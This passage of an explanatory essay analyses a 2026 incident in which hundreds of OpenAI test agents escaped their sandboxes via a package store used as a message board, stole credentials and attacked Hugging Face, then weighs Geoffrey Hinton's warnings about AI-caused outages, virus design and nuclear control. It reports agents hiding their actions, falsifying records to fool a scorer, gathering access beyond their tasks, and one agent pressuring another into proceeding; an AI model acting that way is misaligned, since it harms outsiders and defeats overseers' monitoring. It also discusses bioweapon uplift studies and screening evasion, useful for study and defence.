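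The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's record before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Staff had seen the message board in May and again on 27 June. If they had stopped the test then, the attack on Hugging Face probably would not have happened. OpenAI ran its current monitoring system on the old records and found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus sees a wider pattern of companies meeting such problems with "afterthought, rather than forethought".

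Others think the agents were misaligned, meaning their aims differed from what their developers intended. A leaky sandbox explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them attacked it. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent had misgivings about harming real infrastructure and paused. Another agent, which had no authority over it, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

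When the attack took off, 533 agents were active on the board and had been there for at least four hours. More than 90% of them joined in. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on METR's data, found at least 20 agents that asked themselves whether they should take part and three that considered warning people. METR found none that tried to warn anyone. A few agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and kept out of it, and another rejected a plan to email a dataset's owner for access. So at least some runs of these models could recognise a limit and keep to it, which makes it harder to excuse the rest as not knowing better.

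The agents also worked on deceiving the automated scorer. At least 96 of the transcripts contain entries that agents falsified, apparently as small tests of a method they hoped to use later. In the cases the researchers examined, the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer and never about fooling people, but staff investigating an incident may rely on the same records.

OODA Loop's *What Happened* stresses that the first message board appeared in training, where OpenAI couldn't blame a hacking test. This is probably the strongest argument for blaming misalignment. An agent trying to finish a spreadsheet has no reason to attack the software around it, except that its task is otherwise impossible. But OpenAI had set the impossible task, and its training rewarded some of the agents that cheated, so the misalignment was partly caused by a failure of governance.

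A later OpenAI experiment helps to separate the two explanations. OpenAI ran ExploitGym again on a model with the standing instructions and software setup that its customers get, and found that attacks on infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The models' behaviour therefore depends heavily on how a company uses them, which supports those who blame the test. However, a hundredfold reduction, applied evenly, would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and the attack began with one agent posting logins for the others. Seven agents would have had far less help and might have got nowhere, but relying on instructions alone would still be risky.

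The incident gives mixed support to Hinton's argument about subgoals. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering credentials, access and information that might be useful to the group. This resembles the search for power that he predicts, and it arose from the ordinary goal of getting a high score. But he also expects agents to protect themselves, and many did the opposite. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, and some crashed their own runs to give the others information. Other agents recruited them, sometimes with considerable pressure.

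The security expert Bruce Schneier asks why the US government hasn't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the case to the Morris worm, which a graduate student released as an experiment in 1988 and which disabled thousands of computers. The student was convicted, and a court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. The law was written for people who use programs to break in, and it fits badly in cases where the program chooses the target. No person at OpenAI seems to have intended even the access, so a prosecutor would probably have a harder case.

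### Other tests, and what OpenAI changed

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also harmed outsiders that month, when it submitted malicious code to a public software project during a UK AI Security Institute test. Wijk and colleagues, citing the institute's report, note that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. According to Dubach, OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack was separate from incidents involving the institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI security.

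Similar behaviour in another company's model makes a cause peculiar to OpenAI's training less likely. But both the OpenAI and the Anthropic agents were working on hacking tasks with safeguards off, so we can't infer from either case how often agents do this in everyday use.

OpenAI locked away Internal Model 1 and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It is isolating its tests more strictly, and it is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them. It now requires monitors to read the chains of thought in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within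 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June.

The monitoring depends on agents continuing to write down what they are doing. In July they did so very openly, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read their reasoning. A model that learned to expect a reader might be less candid.

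## Whether the incident resembles Three Mile Island

Hinton compared the Hugging Face incident to Three Mile Island in a Guardian interview on 3 November 2026, about two weeks before he spoke to Channel 4 News. He treated it as an early warning of something much worse: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl ..." *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, the interview by Booth (2026), gives a temporary blackout of financial or power systems as an example. *AI-godfather slår alarm*, a Danish report of the interview by Madsen (2026), mentions banks being out of action for a week. Hinton thinks the world would recover and that the shock would make its leaders, except Donald Trump, take notice.

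Hinton told the Guardian that he isn't a "doomer" and that AI could still bring a wonderful future with much stricter safety rules and independent checks. But he said people might have been better off never developing it. According to Madsen, Hinton thinks Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but would rather make money. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* reports that he also fears a widening gap between rich and poor.

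Reports of the interview differ on who would cause the disaster. 快科技's *AI教父辛顿* (2026) says Hinton described hackers using AI to attack critical infrastructure, and contrasts this with films in which AI rebels. Landymore writes that AI systems might cause it on their own or at the direction of people with bad intentions. Landymore's reading fits the nuclear comparison better, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. If Hinton had only hackers in mind, the July incident is evidence of what AI could do for them, but not a smaller version of the disaster he expects.

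### The accident in Pennsylvania

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the trouble began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and the pressure in the cooling system rose until a relief valve opened to let steam out. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open while the control room instruments indicated that it was closed. The indicator light went out when the control system cut the power holding the valve open, whether or not the valve then shut.

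Cooling water escaped as steam for more than two hours. The staff had no instrument that measured the water level around the fuel, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. They relied instead on the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. Because that level was high, they feared the system would overfill, and they cut back the emergency cooling. The fuel overheated and about half of it melted.

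The reactor's thick containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. The NRC puts the average extra dose among the 2 million people nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and says the release had no detectable effect on anyone's health. The epidemiologist Steve Wing and his colleagues disputed this in 1997, after finding more lung cancer and leukaemia downwind of the plant. But radiation could explain those cases only if the doses were far higher than the official estimates.

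President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It reported in October 1979 that equipment failures had started the accident, but that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Even so, it didn't put most of the blame on them. It criticised their training, the confusing control room and the attitudes of the NRC, which had concentrated on equipment and paid too little attention to the people running it. It found that the main health effect was mental stress.

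The reforms covered much more than the valve. The NRC strengthened its requirements for plant design and operator training, made plants report significant events immediately, and placed at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police standards.

### Chernobyl and the seven-level scale

Chernobyl was a much worse accident than Three Mile Island and had different causes. On 26 April 1986, staff at the plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. They had disabled several safety systems and were running the reactor in an unstable state. When they tried to shut it down, the graphite tips of the control rods briefly raised its power. Explosions tore the reactor open, and the fire lasted about ten days. The reactor had no containment building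 like the one at Three Mile Island.

The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and the authorities moved more than 100,000 people out of the area that year. Thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer. In 2005 a group of UN agencies estimated that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. Other estimates are much higher.

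Governments use a seven-level scale to tell the public how serious a nuclear accident is. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, a leaflet from the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists Three Mile Island at level 5 and Chernobyl at level 7, the highest. Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below, so Chernobyl was nominally 100 times as severe as Three Mile Island.

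This greatly understates how much more harm Chernobyl did to the public. Three Mile Island is at level 5 because of the damage to the reactor core. The highest dose at the edge of the site was below 100 millirem, or 1 millisievert, and an event reaches level 2 for public exposure only if a member of the public receives more than 10 millisieverts. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that Chernobyl released about 47 million curies of radioactive iodine, roughly 3 million times the Kemeny Commission's estimate of about 15 curies for Three Mile Island.

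Long power cuts can kill many people, so naming one after Chernobyl is not necessarily excessive. Millions of Texans lost electricity in freezing weather in February 2021, some for days, and the state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm. That is about eight times the number Chernobyl killed in the first few months, though the cold would have killed some of the Texans even with the power on.

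### How far the likeness goes

The Hugging Face incident most resembles Three Mile Island in that someone in each organisation knew enough to prevent the accident, but people failed to pass on the warnings. In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake of cutting back the cooling. The reactor was at low power, so little harm resulted. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the company that made both reactors wrote a memo urging it to give operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. At OpenAI, one team discovered the agents' message board in May, but word of it never reached the people who led the later security response.

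Staff in both cases were also slow to understand what was happening, but OpenAI's staff had less excuse. The operators at Three Mile Island had a misleading instrument. OpenAI's security tool raised an accurate alert on 27 June, but the company didn't stop the test for good until 19 July, 22 days later.

The comparison is weakest on containment. The containment building at Three Mile Island held even though half the fuel had melted, so a serious failure inside the plant caused little harm outside it. OpenAI's sandboxes failed to contain the agents. The harm stayed small mainly because the agents were only seeking information about a test, and engineers can't count on the next agents having such a narrow goal. In this respect, the July incident is a more serious warning than Three Mile Island was.

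The Hugging Face incident did much less damage than the Three Mile Island accident, which destroyed a reactor, led about 140,000 people to leave home temporarily, and took 14 years and around $1 billion to clean up. Hugging Face lost some private data and had to replace credentials and repair its systems.

In some ways Chernobyl is a closer match for how the incident happened and came to light. Both happened during a test for which staff had switched off safeguards. In both, outsiders raised the alarm before the organisation responsible admitted anything. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation on 28 April 1986, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible.

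Reactors and AI agents also fail in very different ways. Agents can look for a way around a fix, which leaking water in a reactor can't do. OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about in early July, and within days its agents had found a new route to the internet. Agents can also run in hundreds of copies that share the same faults and help each other, including by sharing ways to exploit those faults. Reactors of one design can share a fault too, as Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island did, but they can't move or communicate with each other.

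This difference makes it harder to separate accidents from attacks. The nuclear industry treats them as separate problems, and the IAEA says its scale is not for rating malicious acts. No human attacker was involved at Hugging Face, but the agents stole credentials and hid their actions as a human attacker would. Safety engineers usually plan for parts that fail by chance, and security engineers plan for an opponent who looks for the weakest part. Companies that run agents need to plan for both in the same system.

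The official response has been weaker this time. The Kemeny Commission had about six months and the power to compel testimony, and it took more than 150 formal depositions. One of its members lived near the plant. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and the company set their scope. They had a great advantage, though, because the agents had written down much of their reasoning. Investigators can also run a model again under different conditions, as OpenAI later did, while engineers at Three Mile Island needed years to find out how much of the fuel had melted.

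Nuclear power also had a licensing regulator, the NRC, at the time of the accident. The NRC did not prevent Three Mile Island, but it knew the industry and could close a plant, so Carter and Congress could impose reforms much more easily. No American agency licenses frontier models, although California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI somewhat resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, but the companies invited them.

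Hinton's comparison raises a difficulty for his suggestion that leaders will take AI seriously only after a disaster. American regulators acted after Three Mile Island, without waiting for a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. If he is right about AI, the Hugging Face incident has already had less effect than Three Mile Island did.

### Whether small accidents foretell large ones

The best-known theory of such accidents came out of Three Mile Island. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who wrote a paper for the Kemeny Commission, published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances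 to stop. Together, these properties let small failures combine faster than operators can understand them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. He also warned that extra safety devices can make a system less safe by adding complexity.

The Hugging Face incident fits the first half of this theory very well, because a safety measure became part of the failure. OpenAI had set up a package store so that its agents wouldn't need the internet, but the agents used it as a message board and then as a way to get online.

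The second half fits badly because OpenAI could have stopped the test at almost any time and lost little beyond some results, whereas the operators of a reactor can't switch off the heat in its fuel. Perrow classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled, which means they usually have time to recover from surprises. By his theory, the accident was avoidable, and OpenAI's failure to use that time was ordinary mismanagement.

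Power grids are much more tightly coupled. In August 2003 a software fault in Ohio silenced the alarms in a utility's control room, so the operators didn't realise they were losing power lines. Once the failure began to spread, it reached most of the affected area within minutes, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. An AI agent that caused trouble in such a system might not give people 22 days to react. Perrow's theory therefore supports Hinton's fear most strongly where companies connect agents to grids or payment systems, or where agents break into them.

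Perrow thought that one accident often predicts a larger one. In one chapter he predicted more accidents like Three Mile Island "soon", and Chernobyl followed two years after the book came out. But no American power reactor has had a worse accident in the 47 years since Three Mile Island, probably partly because of the reforms. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control in the 1980s also found organisations that ran complex, dangerous systems with very few accidents. They attributed this to constant training and to letting junior staff stop an operation when something looked wrong.

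Three Mile Island wasn't really a warning of Chernobyl either, because the reactors were of different kinds and failed for different reasons. Soviet engineers had closer warnings. In 1975 a reactor near Leningrad, of the same type as Chernobyl's, suffered fuel damage. In 1983 staff starting up the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power. The IAEA's safety advisers reported in 1992 that Chernobyl's operators hadn't been properly told about that danger. A small accident is most useful as a warning about systems built the same way, and only if the people who run them hear about it. OpenAI's report on its own agents is valuable because any other company whose sandboxes share a package store can look for the same weakness.

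The number of near misses matters as well. Suppose that AI companies have ten incidents a year like the one at Hugging Face, each with a 1% chance of turning into a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year would be

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

Nobody knows either number for AI, and both could rise as companies run more agents and the agents improve. The NRC has made such calculations for reactors since soon after Three Mile Island, using detailed records of every significant fault. Hinton can reasonably say that the July incident makes a disaster more likely than it had seemed. But without similar records for AI, he can't conclude from it that one will happen within 18 months, and the nuclear comparison doesn't support that timing either, since Chernobyl came seven years after Three Mile Island.

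### Testing the forecast

Hinton left some of the terms of his forecast open. It would clearly come true if power or banking failed across a large region for several days or more before the end of 2027, and if either AI agents caused the failure themselves or hackers used AI to do something they could not readily have done without it. Hackers merely using AI would not be enough, because nearly all of them may soon use it for something, even if only to write emails. A shorter failure would be harder to judge. Hinton spoke of "a massive brownout", and strictly a brownout is a drop in voltage rather than a complete loss of power. But if the failure shut down the financial system, as he imagined, few people would argue about whether "brownout" was the right word.

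The forecast seemed to be coming true within days. On 11 November, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and United Airlines delayed flights because of its own failure. Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages on 17 November. Hinton gave his Channel 4 interview that week.

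None of these events fulfills the prediction. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI agents were not responsible. JPMorgan blamed a software bug. Later that month, news came out that hackers had broken into an unclassified CIA system, but they stole information and did not cause an outage.

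Ordinary faults are also the usual explanation for big outages. The security journalist Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, writes that when people ask him whether a cyberattack caused one, the answer is almost always no. He blames decades of underinvestment in ageing systems. One of the few exceptions he remembers is the 2016 attack that cut off Reddit and Spotify by hitting Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic.

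AI played an indirect part in at least one of the November outages. In October, AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems failed to restart after this work and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency itself mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". A much larger failure of this kind would be awkward for Hinton's forecast, because it would be an AI-related disaster without an attack.

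Organisations have to install software fixes quickly because every fix also helps attackers. A hacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take skill and time, but Google reported in November that hackers now use AI agents to do it, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told them that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them. If he is right, defenders will be at a disadvantage for a while, even though they have the same tools.

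There is good evidence that AI can do most of the work of breaking into computer systems. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. OpenAI's agents then got much further into Hugging Face without any human direction. But there is still no publicly confirmed case of AI causing a major power cut or shutting down a banking system.

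Attackers have to do more than break into a network to cause a long power cut. In December 2015, hackers widely believed to be working for Russia cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after spending months inside the networks of electricity companies. Workers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours. To keep the power off for a week, attackers would have to damage equipment that is hard to replace or keep undoing the repairs. A 2007 experiment at Idaho National Laboratory showed that such damage is possible. Researchers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that opened and closed its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. Doing the same across a whole region would take detailed knowledge of many different machines.

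AI is improving quickly and could help attackers acquire that knowledge. A shorter power cut or banking failure in which AI plays an essential part is quite plausible by the end of 2027. A week-long one seems less likely than not, because attackers or agents would have to do something much harder than anything they are publicly known to have done, within 13 months.

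## Whether AI could design a dangerous virus

Hinton's warning about viruses combines the claim that AI can help someone make a known virus with the claim that it can design a new one. The two claims need different evidence. Even if a model were excellent at designing viruses, someone would still have to make the new virus in a laboratory, which is most of the practical work.

Dario Amodei's main argument concerns people without training. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he argued that few people have both the ability and the wish to make a biological weapon, because someone who spends years becoming a virologist usually has a career to lose and no desire to kill. AI could give an angry loner the virologist's ability. Hinton seems to have the same sort of person in mind when he talks about "one crazy person". According to Kennedy, Amodei spoke about AI and biological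 weapons again on 19 November 2026, the day of the flotation.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* that Amodei asked the council in September to support a ban on AI bioweapons. A treaty has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors and relies on each government to police its own citizens.

### Sixteen working viruses

The best evidence that AI can design a virus comes from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. In September 2025, researchers there announced that AI had written complete, working genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and can't infect people. They used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that predict the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a chatbot predicts the next word.

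King, Driscoll and Li (2026) describe the team's method in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, the version published in the journal *Science* in August 2026. Their template was ΦX174, a phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli* and has only about 5,400 letters of DNA. The models generated genomes, software selected the most promising, and the researchers made those and tested them on bacteria. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, they built nearly 300 designs and 16 worked, or about one in 18.

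This was harder than designing a single protein, which AI could already do well, because the genes in a genome have to work together. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* points out that one mutation is often enough to make a genome useless. Some of the 16 designed phages infected E. coli as well as the natural phage or better. A mixture of them also killed bacteria that had evolved resistance to ΦX174, while a similar mixture of natural phages failed. That could be very useful for treating infections that antibiotics no longer cure. It is also some evidence that a designed virus can get past defences that stop its natural relatives, at least in bacteria.

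### How far a phage is from a human virus

The phage work shows that AI can design a working virus, but designing one that is dangerous to people is still a long way off. Evo's models were not trained on human viruses, because their developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms with complex cells, such as people, other animals and plants. The training data did include many phages, and the researchers trained the models further on relatives of ΦX174 before using them to design new phages.

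The researchers could also test their designs quickly and safely, since a phage that works kills bacteria in a dish. Tests in a dish can't show whether a virus would spread between people or make anyone seriously ill, so a designer of human viruses would get much less feedback, and much more slowly.

Length is another obstacle. CAS says the number of designs that researchers must build and test rises much faster with the length of the genome than the cost of the computing does. A crude calculation shows why. Suppose a genome five times as long as ΦX174's, about the length of a coronavirus's, consists of five parts, and each part has the same one-in-18 chance of working as a whole phage did. The chance that all five work is

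(1/18)^5 ≈ 1 in 1.9 million.

No laboratory could build that many. The parts of a real genome depend on each other, so the true odds could be better or worse. But by the same arithmetic, one design in 32 would work if better models raised the chance for each part to one in two, so the obstacle could shrink quickly. The phage result is therefore weak evidence of a danger today, but the size of the gap between phages and larger viruses isn't a reliable guide to how many years it will take to close.

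### A trial with 153 beginners

Designing a virus takes specialised AI models and a skilled team, so Amodei's angry loner would be more likely to ask a chatbot for help with a known virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much chatbots help novices in a real laboratory.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Participants received training in safety and in using chatbots, but not in the biology. All of them could use the internet, and half, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

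Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be chance. The result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot from 2025 could turn a beginner into a virologist in two months.

Almost everyone failed, so the trial doesn't show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, or about 31 and 14 people. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

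Results on the smaller steps suggest that AI helped a little. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with AI succeeded. When the task was to keep human cells alive, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of those without AI, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

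Participants in the trial began with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the trial ended. Most of these models were well over a year old by the time of Hinton's interview, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

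### Expert answers on paper

Some of the same models were already outscoring experts on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment, often with a photograph of the result. In results reported in April 2025, o3 got 43.8% of the answers right, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities, with internet access, averaged 22.1%.

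Participants in the trial could ask o3 anything, but few finished. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Because experts know both, high scores on written tests may be better evidence of what AI can do for trained scientists than for a beginner working alone.

Anthropic has since tested this with experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account of the trial from the system card, the safety report that comes with a new model. Teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with Claude Mythos 5.2 on either bacteriophages or rare earths, apparently as harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

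If the graders are right, Mythos 5.2 let experts do about three weeks' work in two days. Most participants said they couldn't have finished in time without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work. It exaggerated how new its ideas were and was poor at identifying which technical details mattered. This is evidence that AI can greatly speed up an expert's reading and calculation, but not yet that it can replace the expert.

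### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses results like these to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it explained when it released Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. These thresholds match the two claims in Hinton's warning fairly well.

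In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. This doesn't necessarily contradict the trial with beginners, because the trial used models from a year earlier and a company can apply safeguards before it has proof that they are necessary. The CB-1 judgment shows that Anthropic takes the risk seriously enough to apply them, but not that a beginner with Opus 5.5 would succeed in the laboratory.

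CB-2 is harder to judge. In June Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 hadn't crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company then revised its definition of the threshold, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In September it held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold either.

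Zvi Mowshowitz agrees about Mythos 5.2, but he says Anthropic should explain what result would have changed its conclusion. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the faults that limit these models, and he isn't convinced that Anthropic's tests would detect this in advance.

His doubt is reasonable because the tests measure gradual improvement, but a few specific faults may be keeping the models from doing useful work. A model that stopped misjudging which details mattered might produce much more workable plans without being much better at anything else. Anthropic would notice this if it ran the same test on that model before release, but it might not notice if an outsider found a better way to use a model it had already released.

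Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. Setting these triggers in advance would address Mowshowitz's complaint about the missing number and make it harder for a company to reinterpret an awkward result as a release date approaches.

### Whether skill is the limit

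Many scientists doubt that better information would make much difference. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few think current defences are enough. The best argument for their view is that the knowledge has long been public. Researchers first built an infectious virus from its published sequence in 2002, and no terrorist is known to have done the same since.

Earlier attempts at biological weapons also failed for practical reasons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. It turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how healthy cells look, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. In the trial with beginners, participants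 in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, presumably because it showed them what to do.

But the trial doesn't support this argument as strongly as its main result suggests. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends heavily on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. In another task, the models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials. Better models can fix that lack of knowledge without anyone becoming more skilful. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI never showed it a picture, and newer models may also become better at watching someone work and correcting mistakes.

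A trial with beginners can't measure how much AI would help trained scientists. In September Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* adds that the company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Such research often has peaceful uses too, so these cases don't prove that anyone was building a weapon, but they do show that some of the people asking for this kind of help are trained researchers.

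The skill argument is therefore a good reply to Amodei's fear of the angry loner, at least for now. It is much weaker against the fear that AI could help a hostile government or a well-funded group, which can hire skilled people and may lack only a few kinds of rare expertise.

### Three defences

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, as Evo's developers did with human viruses. This works quite well for specialised DNA models, because their developers know which sequences to remove. It works less well if anyone can download the model. In 2025 James Black and his colleagues trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had left out, and it regained some of the missing ability, though on one test of that ability it did only slightly better than chance. Filtering a chatbot's data is harder, because the same biology appears in textbooks and medical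 papers.

Access controls let companies keep the knowledge in a model but restrict who can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections in biology. Organisations doing medical research can apply for Mythos, and Anthropic checks them before giving them access. This approach fits the evidence on experts because it considers who the user is as well as what they ask.

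The filters also get in the way of legitimate science. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* reports that Amodei hopes AI will speed up drug design and research on the genetics of cancer, and researchers in those fields ask many of the questions that filters flag. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on an earlier Fable model by about 85% because too many were false alarms. The company continued to block risky work in virology and toxicology. Hinton's objection to publishing weights applies here too, because users can remove the filters from a model whose weights are public.

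Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any. They can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This is a good defence against copying a known virus, but a new design may not resemble any of those sequences. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software missed them. After suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening can therefore keep up with AI design to some extent, but only if companies keep improving it.

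In June 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, signed a letter urging Congress to have sales of such materials screened, as Fortune (2026) reported. In September Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American protection. When screening is voluntary, a customer whom one company turns away can try another that doesn't check.

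## Whether AI could gain control of nuclear weapons

Hinton's warning about nuclear weapons is vaguer than his warning about viruses. Kennedy reports only that Hinton fears AI might gain access to their control. This could happen in several ways. A government could let a machine make part of the decision to launch. AI could give false information to the people who decide. An AI agent, or a hacker using one, could also break into the systems that carry warnings and orders. Governments' promises mostly address machines making launch decisions, but the best recent evidence of danger involves people who trusted a chatbot's mistake.

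### From warning to launch

The American system is the best documented. If another country attacked, it would work roughly like this.

1. **Detection.** Infrared satellites spot the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later. Software separates the signal from fires, sunlight and ordinary rocket launches.
2. **Assessment.** Officers compare the satellite and radar data and report how confident they are that the attack is real. Software combines the tracks and estimates where the missiles will land.
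3. **Decision.** The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, usually after a call with military advisers. Planners use software to prepare the options beforehand.
4. **Order.** The president reads out a code to prove his identity, and a command centre sends the crews a short encrypted message. Software encrypts and carries it.
5. **Launch.** The crews check the message against codes they already hold, and at least two people must act together to fire. Software stores the targets and guides the missiles.

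A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take less than 15. After detection and assessment, the president might have only a few minutes to decide how to respond.

Software has therefore been part of every step for decades. Most of it follows rules that engineers wrote and can inspect, unlike a language model. There is no public evidence that language models take part in launching nuclear weapons, but they are now much closer to the people who advise on military decisions. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on its classified networks, with help in decision-making as one stated purpose. Anthropic was not among them. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use Claude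 for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk.

### Letting a machine decide

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that China had supported human control of "relevant weapon systems" at the United Nations in 2021. The Lima statement was still progress, because China had not joined a similar promise by the US, Britain and France in 2022. But the statement isn't a treaty and includes no way to check compliance. It also doesn't bind Donald Trump, who succeeded Biden two months later.

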